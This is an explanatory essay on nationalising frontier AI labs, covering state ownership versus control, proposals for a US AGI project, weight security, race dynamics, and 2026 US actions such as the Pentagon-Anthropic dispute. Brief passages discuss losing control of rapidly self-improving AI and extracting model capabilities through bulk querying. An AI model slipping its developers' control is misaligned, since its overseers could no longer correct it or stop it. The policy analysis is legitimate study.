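# How a nationalised frontier AI project could change the state, compared with private labs

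## What would it mean to nationalise a frontier AI project?

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company or its key assets. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, banks and oil fields, and some writers and politicians now raise the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies, known as frontier labs, build these models today. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which each release new models every few months. *AI #195*, by the AI commentator Zvi, listed new releases from all three in November 2026.

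A lab makes a model by training a very large neural network on enormous quantities of text and other data. Training runs on many thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. This is very expensive, but anyone who can copy the finished weights gets the model for almost nothing, which is one reason governments take an interest. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that labs may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights unless their own government helps. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing them, which would give Beijing fuller access to American models than Washington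 has, though he offers no proof.

Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than current products. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Hastings-Woodhouse defines it more strictly, as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain, so two officials could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. Under either definition, AGI could do much of the work that governments now hire people to do, so who runs it also matters for the state.

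### Ownership and control

Owning a company usually brings control over what it does, but law and contract can pull the two apart. For a frontier lab, five decisions matter most:

- Who trains the model? Somebody has to commit the chips, electricity and staff to a training run, and choose what behaviour to train in.
- Who may see the weights? Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards.
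- Who approves release? A lab can use a model internally for months before customers get it, or never sell it at all.
- Who may use it, and for what? A supplier can turn away a customer, and it can also serve the customer but forbid certain uses, such as mass surveillance.
- Who gets the income?

Two American deals in 2025 split these decisions in opposite ways. When the Japanese firm Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, President Trump's conditions for approval included a "golden share", which pays the government nothing but gives it vetoes and the right to appoint one director. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts that within months the company announced it would close its works at Granite City, Illinois, which employed eight hundred people. The administration vetoed the closure, and the works stayed open.

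With the chipmaker Intel, the US government got something closer to the reverse. It took 9.9 percent of the company and became its largest single shareholder (Klaassen 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* describes the arrangement as "capital without control, ownership without governance". Klaassen, who counts forty companies in which Washington now holds equity, still sees such stakes as bids for control. Her view gets some support from the French carmaker Renault, whose board the French state overrode in 2015 using a shareholding it had held for decades. R Street, a free-market think tank, cites the episode as a warning. A stake that has been passive for years can become active when a government changes its mind, provided the shares carry votes.

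*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in *The Cairo Review*, says that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. It suggests asking instead who has custody of a model, who can release it, who has access to it and who has final authority.

### From private lab to seizure

Possible arrangements range from a private lab under ordinary law to full expropriation. Each typically assigns the five decisions as follows, though a statute or contract could assign any of them differently.

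| Arrangement | Who trains the model | Who may see the weights | Who approves release | Who may use it, and for what | Who gets the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab under ordinary law | The company | The company and anyone it admits | The company | The company sets terms within general law | Shareholders; the state only through tax |
| Soft nationalisation | The company, perhaps under licence | The company and government inspectors | The company, but officials can delay or forbid | Officials can bar customers or claim priority | Mostly shareholders |
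| Minority state shareholding | The company | The company | The company, unless the state's shares carry a veto | The company | Shareholders, the state among them |
| Public-private partnership | Company and state together | Both partners | Both, as the contract provides | The state for public uses, the company for commercial ones | Both, in agreed shares |
| National project | One programme under government direction | Staff with security clearance | The government | The government | Depends on the contract; companies may still profit |
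| Full expropriation | A state body | The state | The government | The government | The treasury |

The rows are ordered roughly by how much the state owns, but state control doesn't rise evenly with ownership. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests that governments could hold small non-voting stakes in frontier labs and pay the returns into a public fund. That would change who gets some of the income, but not who makes the other four decisions. A government with no shares but the legal power to stop a release would have far more say over the technology.

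American labs still sit near the top of the table for release decisions, although Washington has intervened in particular cases. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have authority to block training runs and releases, which would move his own company down a row. It also reports that there were no new laws eleven weeks after his first call for oversight.

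In a public-private partnership, the state might supply land, power and chips while the company supplies researchers and code. The two then have to agree on what the model is for.

A national project is a single AGI programme that a government directs, whether or not it owns the companies involved. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the United States might create one without buying the companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president power both to compel companies to accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. A president who directed the supply of advanced chips to one programme could in effect forbid frontier training anywhere else. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act could be used this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

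In a full expropriation, the state takes ownership of the company itself, with or without paying for it. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the labs seized and rejects any rescue of their owners. Even full expropriation would not necessarily create a national project, because a government could own three labs and leave them to compete. It could also direct a single project without owning any labs.

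### Control lever by lever

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, argued that the United States would take control of frontier AI gradually, through many separate measures, and that a single takeover was unlikely. It called this "soft nationalisation". The group was responding to predictions of a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

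Convergence Analysis expected American officials to seek more control over AI as capabilities grew, because private American labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect cyberwarfare and weapons, and Washington has long treated military and technological superiority as a priority it will not give up. It gave three reasons why officials would stop short of taking ownership. First, policymakers credit competition between private firms with America's lead, and merging the labs would remove rivals, incentives and a variety of approaches. Second, several of the corporations behind frontier models were each worth more than a trillion dollars in 2024, and the models were closely integrated with the rest of their business, so seizure would harm shareholders and lead to many lawsuits. Third, the government could meet its national security needs more cheaply by combining lesser measures.

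That last reason is the most important, because a takeover is pointless if lesser measures are enough, even where it is feasible. The group listed thirteen sets of these measures, each running from mild to severe. For computing power, they start with a duty to report large stocks of chips, then move to caps and permits, and end with the state allocating chips or owning the data centres. For management, they start with monitoring and a permanent government liaison inside the lab, and end with officials choosing its executives. In one of the group's illustrative scenarios, rival states lure away American researchers in 2027, and the US government responds with travel restrictions and liaisons. In the most drastic scenario, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI turns out to make bioweapons easy to design, so the government buys the start-up outright and bans similar research elsewhere.

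An obvious objection is that these reasons treat AI like any other industry. Leaders who believed that superintelligent AI would decide their country's survival would hardly be put off by litigation or a fall in share prices. Convergence Analysis has a decent answer. Governments want only certain kinds of control, mainly over security, and ownership would add legal and political burdens without adding much of what they want. Politicians also tend to grasp a technology slowly, and would try smaller measures while they caught up. But this answer assumes that the smaller measures work. If a lab hid a training run, or refused an order during a war, seizure would look much more attractive. The Cairo Review's essay expects governments to progress from visibility (reporting and testing) to conditional permission, then to operational integration with defence and intelligence agencies, with seizure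 in reserve for a crisis or for the failure of everything else. The case for gradual control is convincing that governments would try smaller measures first, but less convincing that they would stop short of seizure.

The term "soft nationalisation" can also be too broad if it covers ordinary regulation. Most American industries face inspections and licensing, and people don't call restaurants partly nationalised for that reason. One workable distinction is that regulation sets general rules for firms to follow, while soft nationalisation begins when officials take part in a particular lab's decisions about training, access or release. Many cases will fall near that line.

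Some of the government's means of control may never be written into law. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading lab and politely ask to follow its progress, while mentioning that it would be a circus if Congress got involved. The Cairo Review likewise predicts that control will advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. If they are right, Congress might never vote on whether to nationalise AI, and so would not have the usual opportunity to attach conditions to a new power.

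### What kind of state power?

Centralised development means gathering AGI work into one project. State centralisation means gathering authority within a state into fewer offices, usually the national executive. Either can happen without the other, though people often conflate them and a national project might well bring both. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give an expert board binding authority over a single government project, including the power to block the training of new models. That would centralise development while keeping some authority from the president. In the U.S. Steel case, only state authority became more centralised. The president gained a new veto, under a law that bars courts from reviewing his finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security, while the steel industry remained private and divided among several companies.

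*The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), distinguishes two kinds of state power, despotic and infrastructural. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups", such as firms, churches or unions. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory, which is close to what other writers call state capacity. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but had trouble reaching most of them. A modern democracy has to bargain over its tax laws, but can then collect the tax from nearly everyone's wages before they are paid.

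Mann sorted states into four types by whether they were strong or weak on each measure. Feudal states were weak on both. Imperial states such as Rome had great despotic power but little reach. Modern capitalist democracies, which he called "bureaucratic", have little despotic power but immense reach. Authoritarian states are strong on both. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended that way, though Mann thought they probably gave up some reach for despotic power. Britain, whose government had to negotiate, mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than either of them did.

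Mann argues that infrastructural power has grown over the long run of history while despotic power has risen and fallen, so a state can gain infrastructural power without becoming a despotism. But he also thought that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules and becomes more likely to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. This is a reason for concern when the case for a national project rests on rivalry with China.

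Frontier AI would almost certainly extend a government's reach, whoever builds it, because officials could use it to read records, check compliance and draft orders on a scale that no civil service could match. Its effect on despotic power is much harder to predict. Mann pointed out that older tools of infrastructural power, such as literacy, coinage and fast communications, never belonged to the state alone. Society as a whole gained from them, so they did not necessarily shift the balance between the state and everyone else. A government that kept the best models for itself would break with that pattern. Private labs that sold to anyone would be closer to it, but their owners, whom nobody elects, could still keep the best models for themselves.

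A comparison of state and private development therefore has to cover three relationships. Within the government, a project that answers to the president could strengthen the presidency against Congress, the courts and the rest of the civil service. Under private development, all of these are customers or regulators of someone else's technology. Between the government and the companies, a lab can check the government if it is able to turn down a military contract, as the government can check a lab if it is able to stop a release. The relationship between rulers and citizens is the hardest to judge. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and those people could refuse. AI that did this work would make their refusal matter less, and it could do so whether a ministry ran the system or a company rented it out.

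## Why does rivalry between states lead people to propose a national project?

The best-known proposals for a national project start from the fear that another country will build AGI first and use it to dominate everyone else, though a government might also want control of frontier AI for purely domestic reasons, such as taxing its profits or protecting jobs. In the American proposals, the feared country is China. The concern in an earlier British proposal was dependence on both China and the United States, and its main example was a British lab that an American company had bought.

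### From DeepMind's sale to a Manhattan Project for AGI

In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would set off an arms race between countries. He thought the country that invested best might become the richest, the strongest militarily, or so advanced in science that it built the first working fusion reactor. He listed nine things governments do to advance their interests in AI, roughly from most to least common, starting with paying for research and ending with nationalising key companies. He expected governments to make much more use of the measures towards the end of the list.

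Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. The British state barely reacted. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) points to a general House of Lords debate on research funding, several months after the deal closed. Hogarth thought Google had been an excellent owner, and that an independent DeepMind would have struggled to find the half a billion dollars it needed over the next four years. He still believed Britain would have been better off had the company stayed independent, and he asked whether the government should buy it back. He did not want a ministry to run DeepMind. In the long term, he hoped for a non-profit international organisation that would treat AGI as a public good.

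Britain never bought DeepMind back. Hogarth later chaired the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models that private labs build. He had also expected Washington to spare Google and Amazon from antitrust action because it needed them strong against China. It later sued both companies, so rivalry with China evidently doesn't override every other government aim.

The American version of the idea became widely known in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes that he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial interest in the subject. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading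 labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He doubted that the government would literally nationalise the labs, and expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the state.

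Aschenbrenner expected attitudes to change as they did in the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid for weeks and then Congress suddenly appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. For AI, he thought the shock might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a lab. He said he was describing what would happen, though he also argued at length that a national project was the only sane option. He expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028. That period has only just begun, and the leading American labs are still separate companies.

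Critics have disputed different parts of the forecast. Kannegieter (2024) thought the prediction of AGI as early as 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that rising investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but denies that a state takeover follows. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives some reasons why it might not. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than double what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government that wants to be heavily involved can also use defence contracts with several companies.

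The idea received official backing in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission asked Congress for authority and money for long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the highest priority in the system that lets defence orders go ahead of others at American suppliers. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that the commission gave no specific funding plan.

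The commissioners compared their proposal to the Manhattan Project, but they meant something looser than a government laboratory. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the commissioner Michael Kuiken said that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese, which doesn't address whether anybody could control it.

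Congress has not created the programme. The top item on the commission's list a year later was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission's 2026 report, published on 18 November, makes thirty recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identifies AI, chips and data security as the report's main concerns.

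### The argument in five premises

Aschenbrenner and the commission leave parts of their reasoning unstated. A full version of the case for a national project needs something like these premises:

1. AGI may give a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.
2. A rival, in practice China, may get there first.
3. Companies cannot protect their model weights from a major intelligence service.
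4. Pooling a country's computing power in one project would lengthen its lead.
5. The state must keep its monopoly on force, so no private person should command a weapon this powerful.

The case for a national project depends on most of these premises together. A government that believed China was a danger but thought the existing labs were fast and secure would have little reason to merge them.

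### Would AGI let one country dominate the rest?

Aschenbrenner's case relies more on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, than on AGI. He expects AGI to automate AI research, so that a decade of progress happens in about a year. He thinks a lead of a few months could then decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The commission doesn't clearly separate AGI from superintelligence. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, then adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that only matched a good engineer or analyst would be enormously valuable, but it's hard to see how it would disarm a nuclear power by itself.

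*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability would have to be very rapid, because gradual gains would leave other states time to catch up or interfere. The new capability would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can refuse orders. Aschenbrenner suggests that stealthy drone swarms could destroy nuclear forces before they launch, but this is speculation about weapons that don't exist.

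If progress is gradual, the advantage may go to the country that uses AI most widely. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the same commission, argues that China's open models and its manufacturing dominance reinforce each other. Anyone can download an open model, so factories, logistics firms and robot makers can adopt AI cheaply, and their use of it generates real-world data. American developers can't easily reproduce this, even with models that do better on benchmarks. If the paper is right, a country might reach AGI first through a closed project at a secret site and still lose much of the economic competition.

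Forethought adds that governments could keep a leading developer from getting too far ahead. For example, they could require it to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. The US government could impose this rule on an American lab but not on a Chinese one, so the rule addresses fears about private dominance better than fears about China. The first premise could still be true, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

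### Could China get there first?

Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead. This is sensible advice for a military planner, but it is weak support for a particular programme because no evidence about China's actual position could count against that assumption.

The available evidence suggests that China is a capable follower in AI but is short of chips. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, citing CNBC, reports the commission's 2026 finding that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still lag behind Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The gap in computing power remains significant, mainly because of American export restrictions. Chinese companies have partly got round these restrictions by remotely using Nvidia chips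 in data centres in Malaysia and other countries.

A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can extract capabilities by sending a rival's model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This method can keep a lab close behind the leader at low cost, but it isn't enough to overtake the leader. We can't tell from this finding how far Chinese labs would get without American models' answers.

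Someone can also extract a model's capabilities without stealing its weights, by using the access that the company sells. A government project that kept its best models to itself would prevent this, but it would lose the revenue that now pays for much of the development. Requiring private labs to screen customers and detect bulk copying would cost less, although it would probably allow more extraction.

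### Could companies keep the weights safe?

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify the project. In his scenario, superintelligence is valuable enough to justify almost any effort to steal it, and he thinks no private company could keep China's intelligence service out if it made the model's weights its top target. Protecting them would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside sealed government facilities and physical defence of the data centres.

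*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project could be secured, goes further and calls every American frontier lab "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside. Outsiders can't be certain of this, but the RAND finding described earlier, that labs may need their government's help against a determined foreign state, also suggests that the labs are vulnerable. This premise is the best supported of the five.

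The threat of foreign attacks is a reason for the government to help secure AI labs, but not necessarily to replace them with a single project. According to Forethought's analysis, a single project would have fewer security systems for an attacker to break into, and would probably get the best protection the government has. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign services might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than all the labs it replaced, it would have more staff to bribe and more buildings to guard. The government could also provide the same protection to several labs, or require them to pay for it.

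Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. A criminal group that could break into a private lab might fail against a military site. China has some of the best spies in the world, and a declared American race to AGI would give it a stronger motive to steal. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, despite its wartime secrecy.

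### Would pooled computing power lengthen the lead?

Aschenbrenner wants to bring together the West's best scientists and "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train AI models). Training would then go faster than if the chips were split among several labs. Forethought accepts that this could speed up development, and adds that the extra speed could make a race less dangerous. A country with a long lead can pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work matters most, with less risk that a rival will overtake it.

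But a central project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams would mean fewer new ideas. China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine.

Suppose separate American labs would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 48, which gives America a 12-month lead. A national project saves six months by pooling chips, then loses four to security clearances, relocation and slower decisions. China sees the project and speeds up by five months. The new lead is:

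12 + 6 − 4 − 5 = 9 months

America gets AGI in month 34, two months sooner than before, but China now gets it in month 43. The project has therefore shortened America's lead from twelve months to nine. Pooling lengthens a lead only if it saves more time than is lost to bureaucracy and the rival's speed-up combined.

Theft changes the result. Suppose a successful theft cuts any lead to one month, and separate labs have a 50 percent chance of such a theft. Their average lead is then half of 12 plus half of 1, or 6.5 months. The table compares this with three other invented cases.

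| Invented case | Lead without theft | Chance of theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs with their own security | 12 months | 50% | 6.5 months |
| One project with much better security | 9 months | 25% | 7.0 months |
| One project that attracts heavier attacks | 9 months | 35% | 6.2 months |
| Separate labs with government security | 12 months | 35% | 8.2 months |

With these numbers, the project must cut the chance of theft below about 31 percent to do better than the labs as they are. The last row is a more serious problem for the project's supporters, because securing several labs does better than merging them, provided that China doesn't respond to the security measures as it would to a declared project.

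Different numbers would favour the project. If China already works as fast as its chips allow, it might speed up by only one month, and the lead would grow to 13 months even before counting better security. Forethought lists this among the ways its own view could be wrong, and the evidence on China's chip shortage makes it plausible. The averages are also misleading, because the country would end up with either a long lead or almost none. A long lead reduces danger only if the leader uses it to slow down, and politicians who had created a project to beat China could find it very hard to justify pausing it for six months.

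The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that nationalising AI would give America's technological lead to its competitors, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). He thinks this loss would be reason enough to reject nationalisation. The Manhattan Project succeeded through control from the top, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a much larger role in the economy. Governments have a poor record with advanced software projects, and no civil service could pay the tens of millions of dollars that top AI researchers earn. Cowen would keep development private and rapid, with careful military procurement and scepticism towards government overreach.

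The argument about pay is strong against a state laboratory staffed by civil servants, but weaker against what Aschenbrenner and Kuiken have in mind, because a contractor can set its engineers' pay freely and bill the government. Cowen's point about competition is harder to answer. Labs that have merged no longer risk losing customers or staff to each other, however well they pay. Skilled people would also have to agree to join the project. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, connects this to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A government could seize a lab's weights and chips in a day, but the people who know how to train the next model could resign.

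Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to be late and clumsy. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi initially got only $6,000 for his atomic research, after months of waiting, and that American officials ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941. He says he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, only that private labs would do worse. Nobody has measured how much would be lost under either arrangement, so this part of the dispute depends on how closely AI research resembles building a bomb. The bomb project had a fixed goal and a clear test of success, whereas a frontier lab has to keep finding new methods. This difference supports Cowen's side, at least until AI can do most of the research itself.

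### Must the state keep its monopoly on force?

Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments and don't let businesses own nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that governments should control superintelligence too, because it would at first be the most powerful weapon. If private labs built it, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the US government without needing loyal staff, since AI would already do most of their work. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries. Labs have only their own governance structures, which he says collapsed when first tested, apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

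This premise is the only one that would still matter if China disappeared. Any state that wanted to keep control of its territory would have to deal with a company that could defeat its army. But the premise gives little guidance on how the state should do it. Aschenbrenner admits in his footnotes that his project would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one. A law could also forbid private labs to develop military capabilities, or require several of them to submit to inspection.

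The analogy with nuclear weapons is also weak because a warhead has no civilian use, while the same AI model might write software, diagnose a disease and plan a cyberattack. Aschenbrenner replies that Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in passenger jets, and he expects companies to sell civilian superintelligence once the dangerous period has passed. But someone in government would have to decide when it had passed, so his answer depends on whether the government could be trusted with the power until then.

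### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence but argue that racing would still be a mistake. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, and governments know it, then China and America would each see the other's project as a threat to its survival. A threatened state might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

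They see only three ways for America to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. America might hide its progress, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would be very hard to conceal. Or China might think it could win, but that would mean the race was close and nobody could spare time for safety. Espionage doesn't make this easier, because China could keep pace with the project by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal it.

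The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more likely. An advantage big enough to defeat every other military would probably require an extremely rapid jump in capability, perhaps from AI that improves itself. Methods for controlling the earlier systems might fail on the new one, and researchers would have very little time to replace them. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled system could give its operators dangerous power within their own country.

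They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, both countries get 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. Each country therefore does best by matching what the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does.

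With these payoffs, a government doesn't need much trust in its rival to prefer restraint. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. This result depends heavily on valuing a solo win at only 2 points. If a government valued it at 9, it would want at least a 50 percent chance that its rival was holding back. If it valued it at more than 10, it would always race, and the trust dilemma would have become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman chose such a low value because they think the winner might well lose control, start a war or destroy its own democracy. Someone who thinks these risks are small will value winning more, and game theory can't settle which view of the risks is right.

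Katzke and Futerman also give an example that helps the other side. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China builds one if America doesn't. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. An agreement with inspections could lower the chance that China builds one, and Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because satellites can see enormous data centres. They admit that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would make inspection harder. I think the larger difficulty is telling a dangerous training run from a commercial one, and the history of arms control supports this view.

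Companies train commercial models on the same chips that a race to superintelligence would use, so inspectors would need to know what a data centre is being used for as well as where it is.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang put less faith in agreements. They start from the same observation, that no major power would accept a rival building a system able to dominate it, and they predict sabotage. A threatened state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the data centre's power supply or computers, and finally bomb the data centre. Because each side could do this to the other, neither could expect to finish a bid for dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,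 and they oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because it would invite such attacks.

A national project would be an unusually good target for sabotage, because it would gather researchers and chips in fewer places and Beijing would know from the announcement what the site was for. The threat of sabotage makes a quick, uncontested victory less likely, but it doesn't make the world much safer. A decisive improvement in AI is harder to recognise than a nuclear missile launch, since it might come from a better algorithm in an ordinary-looking data centre. Governments would have to guess when a rival was close, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. A developer could also keep copies of its weights elsewhere, so an attack might only delay it.

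### What officials and labs said about China in 2026

American politicians still talk about AI as a race. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that members of both parties supported keeping the country's lead at a congressional hearing in June 2026. Two weeks later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks warned that China was eroding that lead. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) said officials cast America as the superhero in this contest.

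Most of the policies that follow from this language are narrower than a national project. The House Homeland Security Committee's report compares cheap Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it worked and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The report calls for an American alternative to those models, better tracking of where businesses use them, and penalties for illicit extraction. The commission's 2026 report drew attention to chips, and UA.News reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of Congress had complained that the department was doing too little. These measures are meant to preserve the American lead by slowing China down, and they leave the labs in private hands.

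The labs also appeal to rivalry between states. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's call in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and Digital Watch reports that OpenAI wanted more government investment to keep America competitive. By 2026 Amodei was also asking for the government to have the power to block training runs and releases, as the previous section described. A lab can consistently want its country to lead and want the government to be able to stop it, but whenever a regulator delays an American lab, someone will say that the delay helps China.

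In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement. A national project would end or weaken the race between companies inside America, but could easily intensify the race between the superpowers. In November 2026, the USCC reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI.

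## How much control have Washington and Beijing already taken?

In December 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government owned a leading AI lab outright, but both had gained some say over the five decisions that matter most for a lab: training, access to the weights, release, use and income. Most of Washington's influence dates from 2026 and comes from a contract dispute, an emergency intervention and a set of voluntary promises. Beijing has controlled the public release of chatbots since 2023.

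### Reporting duties and a government science platform

The first major American measure was a reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Biden ordered any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training run, how it protected the weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the information in quarterly reports.

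Under this order, the companies still made all their own decisions, and officials gained only information about what the companies were doing. The Cairo Review argues that the order mattered anyway because it normalised the idea that the state should have special insight into frontier models. The legal duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule.

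In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which made the government a bigger developer of AI. He told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to use both to train models for research. In his order he compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but he took nothing from the frontier labs, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed up as partners. The mission could still make a national project easier later, because it gives civil servants experience of training models and puts useful data and chips under one department.

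### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who decides what a model may be used for. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

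In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

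Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic still refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, other agencies and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

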